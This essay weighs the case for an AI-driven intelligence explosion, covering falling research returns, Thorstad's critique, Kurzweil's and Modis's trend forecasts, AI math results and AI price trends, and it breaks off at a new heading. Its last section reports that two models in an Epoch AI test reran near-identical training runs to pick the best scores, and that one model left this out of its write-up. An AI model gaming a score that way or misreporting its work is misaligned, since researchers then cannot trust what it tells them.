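Returns fall partly because researchers have more to learn before they can contribute anything new. The economist Benjamin Jones called this the burden of knowledge in a 2009 paper. In US patent records from the last quarter of the twentieth century, he found that inventors' age at their first patent rose by about 0.6 years per decade, that teams grew by about 17% per decade, and that inventors became less likely to switch fields. All three trends make sense if each person can master a shrinking share of what is known.

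They also have other explanations. Cheap travel and email make large teams easier to run, laboratories may list more people as inventors than they used to, and young scientists may wait longer for a job of their own. Even if the burden explains all the growth in teams, it probably explains only a small part of the fall in research productivity. Teams growing by 17% per decade would be about three times as large after seven decades, while research productivity in the US economy fell 41-fold over roughly that period.

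Machine researchers could largely escape this burden, because they read quickly and can be copied with everything they have learned. Thorstad concedes this but argues that the main problem lies in the ideas that remain, not in who looks for them.

### Innovation per head

Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at a US Navy weapons center, made a more pessimistic argument in *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation* (2005). He took about 7,200 important developments from a history of science and technology and divided the number in each period by world population. The rate peaked in 1873. By 2005 it had fallen to about seven developments a year per billion people, roughly the same as in 1600, and he expected it to reach the level of the Dark Ages by 2024.

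The count depends on what the editors of one book considered important, and they may have missed recent developments whose importance wasn't yet clear. The nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler suggested tracking capabilities instead, such as the speed of transport or the cost of computation. Huebner also used US patents per person, which had peaked in 1915. The rate has since passed that peak, rising from 0.4 patents per thousand people in 1915 to about 0.5 in 2019, though changes in patent law make the two years hard to compare.

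Dividing by population also hides how fast technology is changing. There were about twelve times as many people in 2005 as in 1600, so the same rate per head meant about twelve times as many developments a year. Huebner's figures are therefore weak evidence that progress has slowed, although they fit the claim that progress now takes more people.

### Falling returns for people and for machines

These statistics support the claim that people alone cannot set off a runaway. By Bloom's figures, the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years just to keep productivity growth steady, which would be a 200-fold increase over a century. The country has about 1.6 million researchers and would need more than 300 million, nearly its whole present population. Other countries can add researchers too, but the world would eventually run out of people. Even steady growth would not be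 enough for a runaway, which requires growth to accelerate.

Machine researchers would not run out in the same way, but they would face the same increasingly hard problems. Suppose that each doubling of technology doubles the number of machine researchers, and that doubling the researchers doubles the rate of work. If returns fall as they have for chips, each doubling would take 14% more work than the last but only a little more than half as long, so progress would accelerate.

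If research has returns like those for the whole economy, technological progress slows down. US productivity doubles roughly every 40 years, and research productivity halves about three times in that period. Each doubling therefore takes about eight times as much research as the last, so twice as many researchers would need about four times as long to achieve the next one.

Falling returns therefore do not by themselves rule out a runaway, but neither set of figures is a reliable guide to AI research. The chip figures may be too favorable, because chip companies were also building increasingly expensive factories at the same time. The economy-wide figures may be too unfavorable, because they include fields in which better computers help very little.

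### Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis

Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence. But he denies there is good evidence that its intelligence would then grow fast enough, for long enough, to exceed people's by several orders of magnitude. He calls the prediction of such growth an extraordinary claim, so he starts by giving it a low probability and asks for correspondingly strong evidence. Besides citing bottlenecks and physical limits, he makes two arguments about research.

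One writer compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked. The easiest discoveries are made first, and the remaining ones are harder to make. He thinks better researchers do not change this, because it is a property of the problems themselves. Even a small fall in research productivity adds up over many rounds of self-improvement.

The other argument is that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. Thorstad cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modeling, in which exponential growth in computing produced only linear gains in performance. He also points out that the number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence were proportional to that number, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent, which few people would accept.

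Thorstad then argues that the standard defenses of the hypothesis do not meet the burden of proof. Chalmers supports his proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person, arguing that a small difference in ability let Turing design a computer when the average person could design nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful. Turing may also have been exceptional at designing machines without being more intelligent than all his contemporaries.

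In Bostrom's version, the rate at which an AI's intelligence grows is the design effort going into it divided by its "recalcitrance", the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. His model has intelligence doubling in 7.5 months and approaching infinity after 18. Thorstad accepts that recalcitrance might drop for a while, such as just after the first brain emulation, when engineers could make many easy improvements. But he sees no reason for it to stay low, and he reads the history of computing as evidence that it rises.

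A commenter on *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, an online forum post outlining Thorstad's paper, argued that progress can accelerate even if every doubling is harder than the last, as long as the supply of research grows faster than the difficulty. The chip figures are an example. Thorstad notes that some defenders of the hypothesis build falling returns into their models. But the commenter's objection means that the fishing argument needs numbers before it can show that growth would slow down.

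The same commenter disputed that the claim is extraordinary, since some analyses find that the world economy has grown hyperbolically over the long run. That pattern makes acceleration less strange, but it is not a strong reason to expect more of it, because population growth has already fallen below its hyperbolic trend.

Another reader asked why the explosion had to last, when a few days might be enough to end human control. Thorstad answered that short bursts produce something like the population growth between 1800 and 2000, which was impressive but hardly a break in history. He considers a sudden leap to superintelligence even harder to defend than steady self-improvement. The reader replied that the break would come when humans stopped being the most intelligent agents, regardless of how long growth continued.

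Part of this disagreement is about what counts as a singularity. Thorstad says exponential growth is often too slow for an intelligence explosion, because intelligence that doubled every two years would take 20 years to grow a thousandfold. Yet people could hardly keep up with that growth. His argument is therefore strongest against Bostrom's 18-month model and weaker against a singularity defined as progress too fast to follow.

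The argument about linear gains also depends on the scale used to measure them. Chess and Go use Elo ratings, on which a player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score about ten times as much in their games. A steady rise in Elo rating therefore means that the odds of winning grow exponentially. Thorstad is right that defenders of the hypothesis should say what they mean by a thousandfold increase in intelligence, but critics who call the growth linear also need a meaningful unit.

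### The claim that general AI is impossible

Thorstad leaves open whether people can build AI at the human level. Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023), argue that they never can. By artificial general intelligence (AGI) they mean AI that at least equals human intelligence, or copes with the human world at least about as well as people do. Their argument has four premises:

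1. The only way to engineer such an AI is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
2. To emulate a system, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts its behavior.
3. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
4. The human brain and nervous system form a complex system.

If all four are true, AGI is impossible. Landgrebe and Smith argue that the singularity would then be impossible too, because it requires a machine that can design a more intelligent one. They say this machine would have to persuade people to help it in the early stages, which only an AGI could do.

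The behavior of a complex system, in their sense, depends on more of its history than the last step or two, and averaging over time or space loses essential information. Turbulence is one of their simpler examples. They say faster computers would not help, because the obstacle is mathematical, and they compare building an AGI to building a perpetual motion machine. In their view, engineers will never match even a crow's general intelligence.

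Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, distinguishes two claims about modeling the brain. One is that known mathematics may be unable to model it fully, and the other is that it may be logically impossible for any mathematics to do so. He argues that Landgrebe and Smith need the second claim but give evidence only for the first. Mathematicians have proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will stop, but Landgrebe and Smith have no such proof about the brain. They rely partly on the opinions of great physicists that complex systems will always resist mathematical modeling.

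Rapaport, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, where Smith also works, adds that a perfect model may be unnecessary. He compares Landgrebe and Smith's reasoning to saying that the only way to reach the moon is by ladder, and that no ladder is long enough. People manage with incomplete models of the world, and an AI only has to perform within the range of human ability. Engineers also build things without a complete theory of them, including steam engines and computers, which Landgrebe and Smith count among the systems that nobody can fully model.

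The first premise looks the weakest. The developers of today's language models did not start with a predictive model of the brain, and they cannot predict in detail what their own systems will write. Landgrebe and Smith also argued that nobody could collect enough data to train a network to respond appropriately in any conversation. Rapaport wrote in July 2023 that ChatGPT arguably already responded this way, although he denied that it understood what it wrote. The second edition (2025) keeps the core argument, and the publisher says in its list of changes that the argument also applies to large language models.

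Rapaport shows that the impossibility argument fails unless someone can prove that no partial model and no other method would work. His reply does not prove that AGI is possible. He doubted that statistical learning would be enough by itself and expected that it would have to be combined with programs that reason in symbols.

### The mathematics of 2026

Mathematics provides an unusually direct test of whether problems that are hard for people are also hard for machines. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, which contained solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. According to Mowshowitz, the model mostly worked from a single prompt and used an average of about three hours of computing per solution. The prompt told it to solve each problem even if it was open. Ninety of the results addressed problems from one list of the 500 most important in mathematics.

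The model solved roughly 9% of the about 4,000 problems OpenAI gave it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that the company did not disclose which problems the model failed to solve, so outsiders cannot tell whether these were harder than the solved ones or merely different.

On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859, concerns the points where a particular function equals zero. These points determine how closely the number of primes below a given size follows a simple estimate. Forecasters had not expected a solution so soon. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated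 about an AI-assisted proof in 2050. Professional forecasters gave only a 10% chance that another of the Millennium Prize problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, would be solved by the end of the year.

A person still helped choose the direction. In the letter that Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says he had the idea of combining two approaches that worked in a simplified setting, and that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Another mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, had been working on a proof without AI, but his draft of more than 900 pages still had gaps.

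*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in six months. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the record for a single year was four. Counterexamples, which a machine might find by brute search, made up a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. The ranking measures attention rather than difficulty or usefulness, but mathematicians had chosen to write about these problems long before AI solved them.

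Thorstad's fishing comparison needs correcting in light of this, because which fish are easy to catch depends on the equipment as well as the pond. A new kind of problem-solver can make many hard problems easy at once, though it may eventually run out of easy problems too. At 32 problems every six months, the other 68 on djbinder's list would last little more than a year, and the pace will drop before then if the remaining ones are harder. The count covers too short a period to show how quickly returns fall for machines.

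Landgrebe and Smith could answer that mathematics has strict rules, like the games in which they accept that AI can beat people. The results do not refute their claim about general intelligence, but they weaken its connection to the singularity, because a machine without general intelligence in their sense has now done original research at the highest level. Such a machine also would not need to be very persuasive to get human help, since AI companies are already eager to use it.

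### Why mathematics is the easiest case

Alpöge's proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Volunteers confirmed it in about a day, as the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes. They made sure that the hypothesis itself was stated correctly, that the code ran without errors, that it proved exactly this statement, and that several independent checking programs accepted the proof. Understanding it takes longer, though others soon shortened it to 300,000 lines, according to Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?*

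A high failure rate is tolerable when results can be checked easily and reliably. OpenAI's model could fail on nine problems out of ten, and its successes were still worth having. About nine in ten drugs that enter clinical trials also fail, but each failure can take years and cost many millions of dollars. Even in mathematics, checking is not automatic. Only 127 of OpenAI's solved problems came with checkable code, and the three manuscripts the company withdrew had none.

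Mathematics also needs no laboratory. Defector's essay predicts that deductive subjects such as theoretical computer science will change first and experimental ones later, because only an experiment can decide between equally consistent physical theories. It mentions an OpenAI researcher who used 400 million tokens without finding a realistic quantum theory of gravity. One failed attempt proves little, but even if the researcher had found such a theory, it would still have needed a physical test.

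Eliezer Yudkowsky draws a more worrying conclusion from the Riemann proof. He expects the same methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI itself. *Understanding AI*, however, suggests that the ability may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming. A model might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. AI research falls between these two tasks, because its tests are automatic but can be slow or misleading.

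It is also unclear how much these proofs will help with the next problems. Fields Medal winners warned in an open letter that using open problems to test AI could close off lines of inquiry without producing new techniques or understanding. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026) quotes the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating, who found many familiar ideas in OpenAI's earlier proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. At first glance, he thought the full proof was completely different. If it contains new methods, they could make other problems easier, which would slow the fall in returns. If it mostly combines known ideas on a scale people could not manage, machines may be using up a stock of ideas that took mathematicians centuries to build.

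## The historical trends behind accelerating-returns forecasts

Progress can speed up even while research gets harder, as long as effort grows fast enough. Ray Kurzweil believes that history shows such a speed-up and that it will continue to a singularity in 2045. A critic who supplied much of the data for Kurzweil's charts thinks the same history shows that change is now at its peak.

### The law of accelerating returns

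*The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) argues that technological progress accelerates because each stage of technology provides tools for making the next. People also spend more on a technology as it becomes more useful, which speeds up its progress further. Any single technology follows an S-curve and eventually levels off, but engineers then switch to a different one and growth continues. Kurzweil sees the same pattern in biology, from the first cells to the human brain, and treats technology as a continuation of evolution.

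His best evidence comes from computing. He plotted the speed that $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation, for 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers. These machines used five successive technologies: electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. On a chart where exponential growth would be a straight line, the points curved upward. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001.

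Kurzweil explains the curve with a short model. W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and V is the computing power a dollar buys. He assumes that V is proportional to W and that knowledge grows in proportion to V, so

dW/dt = cW

where c is a constant. This gives ordinary exponential growth. He then adds N, the amount people spend on computing, which has also grown exponentially:

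dW/dt = cNW

The growth rate, cN, now grows exponentially too. In this "double exponential" growth, the doubling time keeps shrinking, but the curve, unlike a hyperbola, does not reach infinity at a finite date. Kurzweil accepts that growth would stay finite, and he uses "singularity" to mean a period when progress is so fast that it looks infinite to people who have not enhanced their minds.

The model has no term for problems getting harder. This is equivalent to setting φ = 1 in the growth law X′ = gX^φ, but the falling productivity of research suggests that φ is less than 1.

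Kurzweil extends the law from computers to technology in general. He estimated that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would produce roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. He seems to have counted each decade at its final rate, since a smooth doubling gives about 15,000. Nobody has a unit for measuring overall progress, so this claim is much harder to test than the one about computers.

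Kurzweil's dates come from comparing computers with brains. According to *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025), he estimated in 1999 that a brain performs about 10^16 operations per second, and used Moore's law to predict human-level AI in 2029. In the 2001 essay, he expected $1,000 to buy the computing power of one brain around 2023 and of 10 billion brains around 2049. His date for the singularity falls between the 2029 and 2049 milestones. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), he describes the singularity as the fusion of human and artificial intelligence.

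### When an exponential runs out

The usual objection is that every exponential ends, as when rabbits that reach a new continent multiply until they run short of food. Kurzweil agrees that this is true of any single technology, and in 2001 he expected Moore's law to end by 2019. But he argues that technology as a whole draws on two nearly unlimited resources: the growing stock of tools, and the variety of ideas and market conditions that new technologies come from. He accepts that matter and energy limit computing but did not expect it to approach those limits this century.

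The argument's weak point is its assumption that a replacement technology will always be ready. Computing had changed technology four times by 2001, which is a small basis for a law, and it is a favorable example because its growth had continued. Travel is a less favorable example because airliners fly no faster today than in the 1960s, although trains, propeller aircraft and jets had each raised the top speed available to ordinary passengers. Supersonic airliners worked, but they cost too much to replace ordinary jets. Kurzweil expected three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, to be the next computing technology. Manufacturers now stack memory chips, but they still make them of silicon.

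### How his predictions have fared

Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* contained many predictions for 2009 and 2019, which volunteers later scored. *Assessing Kurzweil* reports that nine volunteers assessed 172 statements about 2009. Of their verdicts, 42% were "true" or "weakly true" and 46% were "false" or "weakly false". A separate group of volunteers was harsher, with 30% of verdicts in the true categories and 57% in the false ones. Kurzweil himself counted 102 of 108 predictions correct in one tally and 127 of 147 in another.

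Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 were less accurate. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that 34 volunteers judged 105 statements and rated 24% true or weakly true and 67% false or weakly false. Many of the failures concerned virtual reality, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images so convincing that a caller could seem to be in the room. Kurzweil also predicted that most classes and meetings would take place remotely, which was false in 2019 but became largely true a year later because of a pandemic.

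These percentages depend partly on how the assessors divided up the text. They counted "intelligent" highways as one prediction, which was wrong, and conventional local roads as another, which was right but easy to predict. Many predictions also depended on the same underlying trend, so they tended to succeed or fail together. The 42% score is far below the accuracy Kurzweil claimed, but it's hard to say how good it is because nobody scored a comparable set of forecasts by other people from 1999.

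A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* noticed that Kurzweil overestimated changes in hardware and biology but predicted software much better. For example, he expected wide use of neural networks, along with speech recognition and machine translation in everyday conversation, which became practical only shortly before 2019. His 2029 date for human-level AI also looks far more reasonable in late 2026 than it did in 1999, and some AI researchers now expect it sooner.

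### Modis's 28 milestones

Kurzweil also used charts of major events, from the origin of life to the internet, in which the gaps between events shrink toward the present. The physicist Theodore Modis had compiled much of the data, but he drew the opposite conclusion. *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2024) restates a 2002 study that combined 13 lists of major events into 28 milestones, most of which are clusters of events with an average date.

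Modis assumes that a milestone's importance equals the complexity it adds multiplied by the number of years until the next one, and that all 28 milestones are equally important. The complexity each milestone adds is therefore inversely proportional to the number of years until the next.

| Milestone | Approximate year | Years to the next | Complexity added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printing, the scientific method | 1461 | 316 | 0.003 |
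| Industrial and political revolutions | 1777 | 123 | 0.008 |
| Modern physics, electricity, cars, aircraft | 1900 | 50 | 0.020 |
| DNA's structure, transistors, nuclear energy | 1950 | 45 | 0.022 |
| Internet, human genome | 1995 | Unknown when he made the fit | Unknown |

He fitted two curves to these scores and used each one to calculate when the next milestones should arrive.

| Next milestones | S-curve | Exponential |
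|---|---|---|
| 29th | 2033 | 2009 |
| 30th | 2078 | 2015 |
| 31st | 2146 | 2018 |
| 32nd | 2270 | 2020 |
| 33rd | 2515 | 2021 |

On the S-curve, total complexity was 50.1% of the way to its ceiling by the 28th milestone. The complexity added per milestone would therefore be at its maximum now, and milestones would become rarer. Modis observed that the exponential had predicted five new milestones in about 20 years and that none had appeared.

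That is good evidence against the exponential curve Modis fitted, but weaker evidence against Kurzweil. Modis measured time by milestone number rather than in years. On his curve, each gap between milestones is about 47% as long as the one before, so infinitely many milestones fit into the years before about 2021. In calendar time, this curve is a hyperbola. Kurzweil's double exponential never becomes infinite, and he did not expect the singularity until 2045.

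The evidence for the S-curve is also thin. By Modis's account, both curves fit the data about equally well except for the last point, so the case for a peak depends largely on the 45 years between 1950 and 1995. Adding a milestone in 1971 for the microprocessor and the first moon landings would split that gap into gaps of 21 and 24 years. The scores would then be 0.048 and 0.042, and the apparent leveling off would become a sharp rise. The date of the 28th milestone is itself uncertain, since Modis gives 1995 in his list and 1990 in his discussion.

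The choice of milestones may also produce the apparent acceleration. His list has roughly three milestones for every factor of ten in distance from the present. People who remember recent events better than distant ones could make such a list in any century, whether or not change was speeding up. Using 13 lists reduces the effect of one person's taste, but not of a bias that all the lists share.

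*Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) concludes that statistical error makes it almost impossible to estimate a reliable date for a singularity, and gives the example of Charlemagne attempting an estimate with data up to the year 800. A similar exercise is possible with Modis's list, where the three gaps leading up to the milestone of about the year 560 lasted 6,093, 2,470 and 997 years, each about 40% as long as the one before. Anyone who continued that pattern would have expected infinitely many milestones by about 1236.

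S-curves can mislead too. According to Fisher and Severini, Modis fitted one to internet use in 2005 and expected it to level off at around 72%, though he did not present this as a firm scientific forecast. In the United States, internet use is now about 92%. An S-curve for a share of the population at least has an obvious maximum, 100%, but Fisher and Severini argue that applying one to all of history assumes the limit it is supposed to explain.

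Even the limit Modis proposed for computers would allow a singularity. *The "crisis of noosphere" as a limiting factor* (2014) gives his maximum as 10^25, compared with more than 10^50 for Kurzweil. If the unit is operations per second for $1,000, as in Kurzweil's charts, then at Modis's maximum $1,000 would buy the computing power of 500 million brains, based on Kurzweil's estimate of 2 × 10^16 operations per second for one brain.

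### Complexity as the growth of entropy

Modis supports the S-curve with an argument from entropy. He defines entropy as a system's information content and complexity as its capacity to take in information at a given time. Complexity is then the rate at which entropy grows:

C = dS/dt

In a closed system, entropy rises toward a maximum. If it follows an S-curve, it grows fastest at the midpoint, so complexity peaks there and then declines. Modis treats the running total of his milestone scores as an approximation of the world's entropy. He concludes that human society has reached the midpoint and that complexity will soon begin to fall.

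He concedes that the equation follows directly from his definitions. It therefore cannot be evidence that complexity in the ordinary sense will decline. For that evidence, he relies on an experiment in *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* (Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette, 2014).

The researchers simulated cream mixing into coffee on a square grid. At the start, cream filled the top half and coffee the bottom half. At each step, the program swapped two neighboring cells, one with coffee and one with cream. To estimate entropy, the researchers saved the grid as a file and compressed it with a standard program. Random patterns compress badly, so the compressed file grew as the liquids mixed. To estimate complexity, they blurred the grid by averaging nearby cells before compressing it. This file was small at the start, when the picture was two plain blocks, and at the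 end, when it was a uniform brown. In between, tendrils of cream made it larger.

Complexity rose and fell, but it was not the growth rate of entropy. Aaronson and colleagues also tried a version in which particles of cream moved independently and could share a cell. The entropy estimate jumped at the first step, so its growth rate peaked long before the middle of the process. Entropy also grows fastest at the beginning of ordinary diffusion, because the mixed layer thickens with the square root of time. Aaronson and colleagues proved that complexity never becomes large when the particles do not interact, even though entropy still rises. This difference between the two versions would be hard to explain if complexity were simply the growth rate of entropy.

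The cup in the simulation is also a closed system. Modis acknowledges that the world his milestones describe is open, so the second law does not require its complexity to peak at any particular time. He points out that the sun is near the middle of its life, but that would place a peak somewhere within a few billion years, not in the 1990s. The universe as a whole may be closed, but Aaronson and colleagues put its final state about 10^100 years away, so it is nowhere near halfway there in years. Modis can place the midpoint near the present only by counting milestones instead of years.

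### Is AI the 29th milestone?

Modis wrote that nothing in the previous 25 years had compared with the internet, DNA or nuclear energy. He suggested that achievements in AI, robotics, bioengineering and other fields might together form the milestone due in 2033. Since then, more than a billion people have started using AI, and it has solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics. AI therefore seems to qualify as a milestone if the internet does.

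If the milestone dates from the release of ChatGPT in 2022, the gap since 1995 is 27 years. The S-curve's prediction of 38 years was closer than the exponential's 14. But the 28th milestone's score would be 1/27, or 0.037, which is two thirds higher than any previous score and well above the peak of Modis's curve. A new fit would probably move the S-curve's midpoint later and raise its ceiling. It would also slow the exponential and postpone the date at which that curve reaches infinity.

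The result depends heavily on the chosen date. Many people trace the present wave of AI to 2012, when a neural network won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. That gives a gap of 17 years, close to the 14 that the exponential predicts. If historians instead choose 2033, the S-curve will appear to fit perfectly. Because Modis averages the dates of events in a cluster, how AI advances are grouped could determine which curve fits better.

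### Chips and the price of AI

Narrower trends avoid most of these choices, because they measure the same thing in the same way over time. Kurzweil's forecast that $1,000 would buy 2 × 10^16 operations per second around 2023 can be checked. Nvidia's best gaming card that year cost $1,600, slightly less than $1,000 in 2001 money, and could do about 3 × 10^14 16-bit operations per second, which fell short of the forecast by a factor of about 60. However, Erdil estimates that the brain performs only 10^15 operations per second, and the card was within a factor of about three of that.

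The expected acceleration did not happen either. The formula Kurzweil fitted to his 49 machines implies a doubling time of about 1.2 years in 2000 and 0.9 years in 2023. Stanford University's AI Index, as reported by R&D World, found that the performance of AI chips has grown by 43% a year, doubling every 1.9 years. It also found that each year hardware costs fell by 30% and energy efficiency improved by 40%. This is rapid exponential growth, but it is slower than the rate Kurzweil reported in 2001, and his law predicts that it should be faster.

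The price of AI has fallen much faster than the price of chips. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarizes a study by Epoch AI of what it costs to reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. The cost of using the cheapest model able to reach the score at each date fell by about 47% per quarter, or 13-fold a year. For example, OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on a test of PhD-level science in January 2025 for about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents per question.

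Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* lists the annual rates for the technologies that Epoch AI compared with AI. The last column shows how long a tenfold fall would take at each rate.

| Technology | Period | Price divided each year by | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI at a fixed test score | 2023–2026 | 13 | 11 months |
| DNA sequencing | 2001–2025 | 1.84 | 4 years |
| Computing | 1940–2001 | 1.51 | 6 years |
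| Lithium-ion batteries | 1991–2024 | 1.16 | 16 years |
| Household electricity, US | 1892–1973 | 1.05 | 47 years |

Cheaper chips explain only about a seventh of the fall in AI's price, measured on a logarithmic scale. The rest must come from better software, smaller models, more efficient operation and competition between companies. The fall also slows, from 66% per quarter when a model first reaches a given score to 32% per quarter two years later, according to Roodman and Bye. They suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up, in which case part of the early fall comes from shrinking profit margins rather than cheaper computing.

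Other methods give much lower figures. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated that the price of a fixed level of performance falls five- to tenfold a year. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, analyzed 21,024 posted prices and found that they fell about 10% a year for the same model, or about 50% a year after adjusting for quality. The price per completed task had stopped falling, because newer models write out long chains of reasoning and so use more text. Epoch AI's calculation includes the amount of text a model uses, but assumes that customers always switch to the cheapest model that is good enough.

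The estimates also depend on which tests researchers include. When Zhu left out tests whose questions might have leaked into the models' training data, the ranking of the models hardly changed, but the estimated annual price trend changed by about two thirds. A ranking can therefore be reliable even when the rate of progress calculated from the same scores is not.

### Why cheaper is not the same as more intelligent

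Epoch AI's measure tracks the price of a fixed level of performance, so the price of a 75% score could fall to almost nothing without any model ever scoring 76%. Meanwhile, the cost of training the most advanced language models has risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, according to separate Epoch AI research cited in Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*.

Epoch AI also tracks the abilities of the best models with an index that combines many tests. Since the first "reasoning" models appeared in September 2024, the top score has risen in a straight line by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without this feature. The higher rate after a change of method looks a little like Kurzweil's succession of technologies. But, as with chess ratings, a straight line on such a scale doesn't show whether intelligence is growing linearly or exponentially.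 In November 2026, Epoch AI tried the two highest-scoring models on its own work, and neither met its standard for employees.

Lower prices still matter for a runaway, because the same budget can pay for more machine researchers. They can also compensate for limited ability when a computer can check the answers. At the two prices for the science test, 725 attempts cost as much as one did 18 months earlier. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand independent tries, it has a 52% chance of solving it at least once in 725 tries. If a proof checker can then identify the correct solution, the extra attempts amount to a new ability.

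### What a trend can show without a mechanism

A long, steady trend is good evidence about the next few years if its causes stay in place, but it cannot show how long they will. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's spending on computing grew from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and is rising fourfold a year. At that rate, it would exceed the output of the world economy in less than six years. Its growth must slow before then, but its steadiness so far does not indicate when. Any trend in computing or AI performance that depends on this spending would slow too, unless better methods made up for it.

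Trends are also a poor guide to abilities that do not exist yet. Erdil cites a 2016 table of AI's abilities that did not include programming, mathematics, image generation or answering questions, which seemed the most important abilities nine years later. He argues that extrapolation works well for tasks AI can already do to some extent, but that for other tasks forecasters should estimate how much computing, data and searching for better algorithms they would take. In March 2025 he estimated that AI developers already had as much computing power as a brain needs and, for most tasks, as much data, and that they lacked only algorithms as good as the brain's.

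Kurzweil combined both approaches in his forecast for 2029, extending a trend in hardware to an estimate of the computing power the brain requires. He knew that hardware would not be enough and expected the software to come largely from copying the brain, with the help of microscopic robots that would scan it from inside by 2030. Today's AI instead learned mainly from human writing. If human-level AI arrives in 2029, he will have been right about the date but mostly wrong about how engineers would build it.

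## Tests and forecasts of AI speeding up AI research

An intelligence explosion would begin with AI systems that speed up AI research, so there should be early signs of one. AI would complete research projects that used to need people, models would improve at a rising rate, and some of that improvement would speed up research further. Researchers have started looking for these signs, but the independent tests are small and much of the other evidence comes from companies that sell AI.

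### Tests of independent research

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarizes Epoch AI's test of whether AI could invent a training method as good as one that people had just invented. The human method, SDPO, has a model act as its own teacher and learn from its earlier mistakes. The two models in the main test, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, had never seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and a strong existing method to improve on, but no internet access.

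Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain but made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared scores at similar training times and counted only the parts of the method the rules allowed, the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from older methods that Sol had learned in training. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models also reran nearly identical training runs and kept the best results. If a score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above average even if the method does nothing. Fable 5 described its reruns in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and Sol did not mention its reruns in its write-up. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, did not fully match SDPO either, although they had probably learned about it in training, so carrying out a known idea was also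 difficult.

Much research has no score to improve, unlike Epoch AI's task. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents running Claude Opus 4.8 on the central questions of two unpublished papers. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a table of data differs from what a model expects. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI use, and GPU time for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agents' papers on a six-point conference scale. They gave one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

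The agents did all the engineering, including repairing rented computers that kept crashing and running hundreds of experiments. Nine of eleven collaborators surveyed in advance had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. The agents' judgment was much worse than their engineering. The one working on tables rejected six approaches in the first 14 hours, mostly after small tests with artificial data, and never started over, although more than 100 hours remained. It concluded that no such detector could exist. The setup's AI reviewer repeatedly rejected the agents' drafts, and they responded mainly by adding caveats. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. In a repeat of the tables project, GPT-5.6 Sol used up the money in just over two days and failed in much the same way.

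Two papers and one training method are a small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core members had publicly doubted that runaway self-improvement was close. The comparison with people is demanding because SDPO is a human idea that worked, and many human teams with the same budget might have found nothing. Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's ability to do advanced AI research, which may have lowered its score in Epoch AI's test.

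AI agents do much better when a computer can score each attempt. For example, they have beaten human experts at making small language models train faster. How close AI is to automating its own development therefore depends on how much of that work is improving a known score, and Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know.

### What AI companies measure

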